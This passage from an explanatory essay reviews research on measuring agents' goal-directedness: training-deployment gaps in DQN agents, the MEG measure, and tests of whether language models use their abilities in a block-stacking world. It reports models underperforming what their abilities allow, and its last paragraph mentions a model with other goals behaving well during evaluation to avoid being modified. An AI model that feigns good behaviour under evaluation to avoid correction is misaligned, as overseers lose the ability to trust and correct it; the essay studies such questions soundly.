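The problem is worse with longer episodes, because the sampling term grows with H², while regret in deployment can't exceed H, the number of steps per episode. With 100 steps, it takes about 1.6 million episodes to bring the sampling term below 100, the maximum possible regret.

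The policy term does not shrink however long the agent trains. This is partly because the proof allows for the largest possible change of policy, and partly because of the definition itself. Suppose the agent from the stop-or-go problem stopped at A in half of its training episodes, and its final policy always goes on at A and is careful at B 30% of the time. It loses 7 on average in deployment. Only half of the training episodes include B, so the average loss in training is 3.5. The gap is therefore 3.5 even though the environment has not changed, and more episodes in the same proportions would not reduce it.

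The proof also requires the policy to change very slowly. With four actions and 5,000 episodes, the KL divergence between one episode's policy and the next may be at most about two ten-millionths in any state. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value exceeds this limit as soon as that action changes in a single state. The agents in the experiments chose actions this way, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. The experiments can still show whether the gap moves in the directions the bound suggests.

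### Taxis and cliffs

Qian and colleagues trained deep Q-networks (DQN), neural networks that learn by Q-learning, in two small environments. In Taxi, which has 500 states, the agent drives around a grid, picks up a passenger at one landmark and drops them at another. Cliff Walking, the grid with the cliff, has 48 states. During training, but not in deployment, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one at a fixed rate. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

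Because the environments are small, Qian and colleagues could calculate the gap with almost no guesswork. They computed Q* exactly for both the training and deployment versions by working backwards from the last step, and they had access to the probability of reaching each state.

They don't mention rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires. The episode rewards they report are negative, which is impossible on that scale. A fall from the cliff gives a reward of −100, so we would have to divide the gaps in Cliff Walking by about 100 to compare them with the bound. The largest gap in the next table would then be about 2, while the sampling term is 27 even for the shortest episode in which an agent can reach the goal.

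They tested three hypotheses:

1. Methods that keep the network's value function simple should reduce the gap.
2. Domain randomisation, which varies the environment's parameters during training, should reduce it too.
3. A higher rate of random actions in training should increase it, because training then differs more from deployment.

The most detailed results concern L2 regularisation, which penalises the network for large weights. The rate of random actions was 10%.

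| L2 strength | Taxi: gap | Taxi: reward | Cliff Walking: gap | Cliff Walking: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 ± 22.9 | −42.8 | 206.7 ± 26.5 | −96.3 |
| 10⁻³ | 15.1 ± 5.7 | −16.2 | 150.1 ± 18.1 | −43.2 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 17.2 ± 5.7 | −18.1 | 204.5 ± 24.5 | −41.9 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 27.0 ± 25.0 | −13.5 | 167.8 ± 12.8 | −41.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19.3 ± 6.8 | −15.0 | 206.7 ± 46.3 | −41.8 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 16.2 ± 5.6 | −22.2 | 162.7 ± 16.8 | −41.2 |

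With a strength of 10⁻³, the best of the five that the researchers tried, the average gap fell by 57% in Taxi and by 27% in Cliff Walking. Choosing the best of five makes both results look somewhat better than they are. If the spreads are standard deviations over the five seeds, the fall in Cliff Walking is about four times its standard error and is unlikely to be chance. The fall in Taxi is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with so few runs.

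The results at different penalty strengths do not fit well with the explanation that L2 regularisation works by keeping the value function simple. Under that explanation, a stronger penalty should generally have a larger effect. In Cliff Walking, strengths of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ made almost no difference to the gap, while the weakest penalty, 10⁻⁷, reduced it by 44. In Taxi, the weakest penalty did nearly as well as the strongest.

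Two other regularisation methods also reduced the gap, layer normalisation more in Taxi and weight normalisation more in Cliff Walking. Domain randomisation reduced it in both environments, especially in Cliff Walking.

To test the third hypothesis, Qian and colleagues raised the rate of random actions from 0 to 10, 30, 50 and 70%, and found that the gap rose with it. Part of this rise comes from how the gap is measured. When the environment overrides the agent more often in training, each bad choice causes a smaller loss there. For example, an agent that starts at B and is always careless loses 10 in deployment. If training overrides 10% of its actions, the loss from its choice there is only 9, and the gap is 1. If training overrides 70%, the loss is only 3 and the gap is 7, even though the agent behaves in exactly the same way.

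An additional experiment in the appendix averages the deployment losses over the states that an optimal policy would visit instead of those the agent visits. The text reports that this version of the gap correlates negatively with the environment shift, which is the opposite of the hypothesis, but calls the result consistent with the main analysis. This may just be a writing error.

The experiments only partly support the hypotheses, although the paper's abstract describes them as being "in full agreement". The averages mostly move in the predicted directions, but the L2 results don't support the proposed mechanism, and the effect of random actions would appear to some extent in any imperfect agent. Two environments and one learning algorithm are also a narrow basis for advice about the robots and trading systems that Qian and colleagues have in mind.

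### What a small gap leaves open

An agent can have a small gap and still lose a lot, because the gap measures only the difference between its losses in training and in deployment. An agent that is always careless at B loses 10 in both environments, so its gap is zero. If further training cut its loss to 1 in training and 5 in deployment, it would do better in both, but its gap would grow to 4.

Something similar happened in Cliff Walking. In the appendix's version of the experiment, Qian and colleagues report that the gap was small at first, when the agents kept falling off the cliff and their episodes ended quickly. The small gap at this stage was therefore a sign of incompetence. The gap grew once the agents had learned to avoid the cliff but could not yet find the goal, and it shrank again when they began to reach it.

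The table shows the same problem in trained agents. In Cliff Walking, an L2 strength of 10⁻⁶ more than halved the average cost of an episode but left the gap at 206.7. In Taxi, the strength with the highest reward, 10⁻⁵, also had the largest gap of the five. Within each setting, Qian and colleagues find correlations between gap and reward of −0.32 to −0.56, which they call strong, though moderate would be more accurate. The gap helps assess whether losses in training reliably predict losses in deployment, but judging how well the agent acts requires the losses themselves.

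In larger environments nobody can compute Q*, so Qian and colleagues propose a practical metric that replaces it with the agent's own estimates, Q̂. For each training state, the metric subtracts the Q̂ of the chosen action from the highest Q̂ of any action. An agent that always takes the action it rates highest therefore scores zero, however wrong its ratings are. If it estimates that carelessness at B is worth 12 and care is worth 10, it will always be careless and lose 10 each time, but still score zero.

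The theory allows for such errors. If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, the bound on the gap grows by 2Hε. In this example ε is 12 and H could be as low as 1, so the bound grows by at least 24, which is more than the agent could lose. The practical metric is informative only if we already know that the agent's estimates are good. Otherwise it measures only whether the agent acts consistently with its estimates, which it can do without succeeding.

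### Goal-directedness as predictability

Another kind of test measures how well a goal explains what an agent does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turn this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

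To calculate it, one starts with a utility function that the agent might be pursuing. For each level of expected utility that some policy can achieve, one finds the most random policy that achieves it. In an MDP, these are softmax policies based on a version of Q* that allows for later randomness, and they differ only in the inverse temperature, here called β. One then picks the β that best predicts the agent's actions, and compares its predictions with those of pure chance:

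MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log πβ(action) − log(1/n))]

Here n is the number of actions available, the sum is over the agent's decisions, and the expectation is over what the agent actually does.

MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best softmax model also gives an 80% probability to the mouse moving towards the cheese. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse has a MEG of 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the MEG, because halving β gives the same predictions.

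A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the location of the cheese and β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such agents a negative score instead.

They tested the measure in a version of the cliff grid with 4 rows, 10 columns and a wind that pushes the agent towards the cliff 30% of the time. The optimal policy for reaching a single goal square had a MEG of 37.8. When they enlarged the goal to two, three and four squares, the optimal policy's MEG fell to 21.4 and 16.8 and then rose slightly to 18.9. They attribute the decline to more policies doing well when the goal is easy, which makes success weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. All four policies were optimal and had no regret, so MEG does not measure rationality in any of the senses discussed so far.

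In another experiment, the agent acted at random some of the time. Its MEG for the environment's reward fell from 37.8 to 2.4 when it did so at a rate of 10%, and to 0.2 at 50%. The drop was probably so steep because the model assumes a softmax agent, which makes a mistake less often the more reward it would lose. This agent stepped towards the cliff as often as it took any other wrong step, so the model predicted its behaviour badly.

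When researchers don't know the utility function, they can search for the one that fits best. MacDermott and colleagues did this with a small neural network that represented possible utilities of states. The agent that took 10% of its actions at random then scored 26.1, ten times its score for the environment's reward. The search may miss the best function, so its result is only a lower bound. With the single goal square, for example, the search found a score of 34.3, although the true reward is also a function of the state and scores 37.8.

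### Whether language models use what they can do

Neither regret nor MEG separates an agent that can't do better from one that doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of abilities − random return)

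A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if that is not very well, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. Like bounded optimality, the measure compares an agent with what it could achieve within its limits, but those limits come from tests of the agent's abilities rather than a description of the machine it runs on.

At B, a random choice earns 5 on average. The three measures then rate agents as follows:

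| Careful at B | Expected loss | MEG | GD, if the agent is able to be careful every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 0.69 | −1 |
| 30% of the time | 7 | 0.08 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 3 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Always | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |

If the agent in the fourth row could be careful at most 70% of the time, its GD would be 1 instead of 0.4, but its loss and MEG would stay the same.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. With one measurement each, an 8 cm block looks taller than a 9 cm block about 20% of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each block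 reduces this to less than 1%.

The researchers also tested how well a model can measure by separately asking it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a model that makes errors of this size and always picks the two blocks that look tallest. Suppose that with five blocks this simulated model builds towers of 17.4 cm on average, the real one builds towers of 16.8 cm, and random towers average 15 cm. The real model's GD is (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.75. The tallest possible tower averages 17.5 cm, so the real model falls short by 0.7 cm, and limited ability explains only 0.1 cm of that.

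The three other tasks involve dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model knows the heights and only has to name the best division. With five blocks, there are 15 possible divisions. In another, it also has to build the towers while the environment replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupts it with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combines building with noisy measurement. The researchers ran each model 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

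Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but appeared to fall somewhat short in the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it took no more and built poor towers.

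The goal-directedness score reflected how well a model did in the full task compared with in isolation, rather than its performance alone. No model did the building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built as well in the full task as in isolation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost without error in isolation but did no better than the others in the full task.

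The shortfall may instead arise because models get worse as the text they have to process gets longer. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the task themselves, so text length does not explain most of the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception and did get worse in long conversations.

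In a test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling the model to "really go for it" improved its performance slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its abilities allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, with some exceptions, in a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that the measure captures a stable trait, though all the tasks involve the same blocks. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing this properly would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

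The measure assumes that models try harder on short subtasks than on the full task. If a model makes equally little effort on both, the researchers will underestimate its ability and give it a full score. A low score can also have a harmless cause, because the score reflects only the goal stated in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early could be serving that aim well.

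The results are also dated, since the researchers queried the models in March and April 2025. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the environment's responses.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

All these measures compare behaviour with a goal, but behaviour alone does not determine what that goal is. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, and any deterministic policy is optimal under a reward function that gives reward only for the actions that policy takes.

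MEG avoids the constant reward because, if the agent's actions don't affect its utility, the most random policy is pure chance and the score is zero. It avoids the custom-made reward only if researchers exclude the agent's own actions from the variables the utility can depend on. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy would otherwise get the highest possible score, and that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little.

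The difficulty is greater when the agent may be irrational, because then we have to infer both its goal and its errors from the same behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examine this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They treat a policy as the product of a reward and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. For an agent that is always careless at B, many pairs give the same policy:

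- The agent maximises a reward that pays for carelessness.
- It minimises a reward that pays for care.
- It has no preferences and simply acts carelessly.
- It wants the reward of 10 for care but makes a systematic mistake.

More observations can't distinguish the four explanations, because all four predict the same action in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces the policy. To describe an agent that perfectly maximises a custom-made reward, we need only that program and a short, fixed instruction to give a reward of 1 for whatever the program does, so the description is barely longer than K. No correct explanation can be much shorter than K, because the planner and the reward together must be enough to reproduce the policy. The explanation in which the agent has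 a sensible goal and makes a particular mistake can therefore at best be about as short as the absurd ones. It will often be longer, because it also specifies which part is goal and which part is error, and the behaviour doesn't reveal this.

The choice between explanations matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Someone who thinks it wants the 10 would warn it to be careful, while someone who thinks it likes carelessness would leave it alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, which observation can't provide. We might assume, for example, that an agent made a mistake if it later regrets its choice.

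Each of the tests above relies on an assumption of this kind. Qian and colleagues assume that the training reward is the right standard, and Everitt and colleagues assume that the instruction in the prompt is. MacDermott and colleagues assume that the agent cares about some chosen set of variables, and even then their score doesn't distinguish an agent that maximises a utility function from one that minimises it. These assumptions are reasonable for testing whether an agent does what its designers or users want, but they don't justify the claim that the agent failed by its own standards.

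*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and finds that looking for goals inside a model is also problematic because it is unclear what would count as one. It proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many agents. The argument is strong against the idea that a single score could reveal an agent's real goal, but weaker against tests like Everitt and colleagues', because anyone can repeat the test and compare what a model does in the subtask with what it does in the full task, whatever they think about goals.

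Researchers can examine a trained network's internals as well as its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the environment to see which goals still predict what the agent does, and applying their measure to the network's hidden states. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which describes itself as a first step, combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internal representations. It includes the representations on the grounds that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as models become more capable, since a model with other goals may behave well during an evaluation to avoid being modified.
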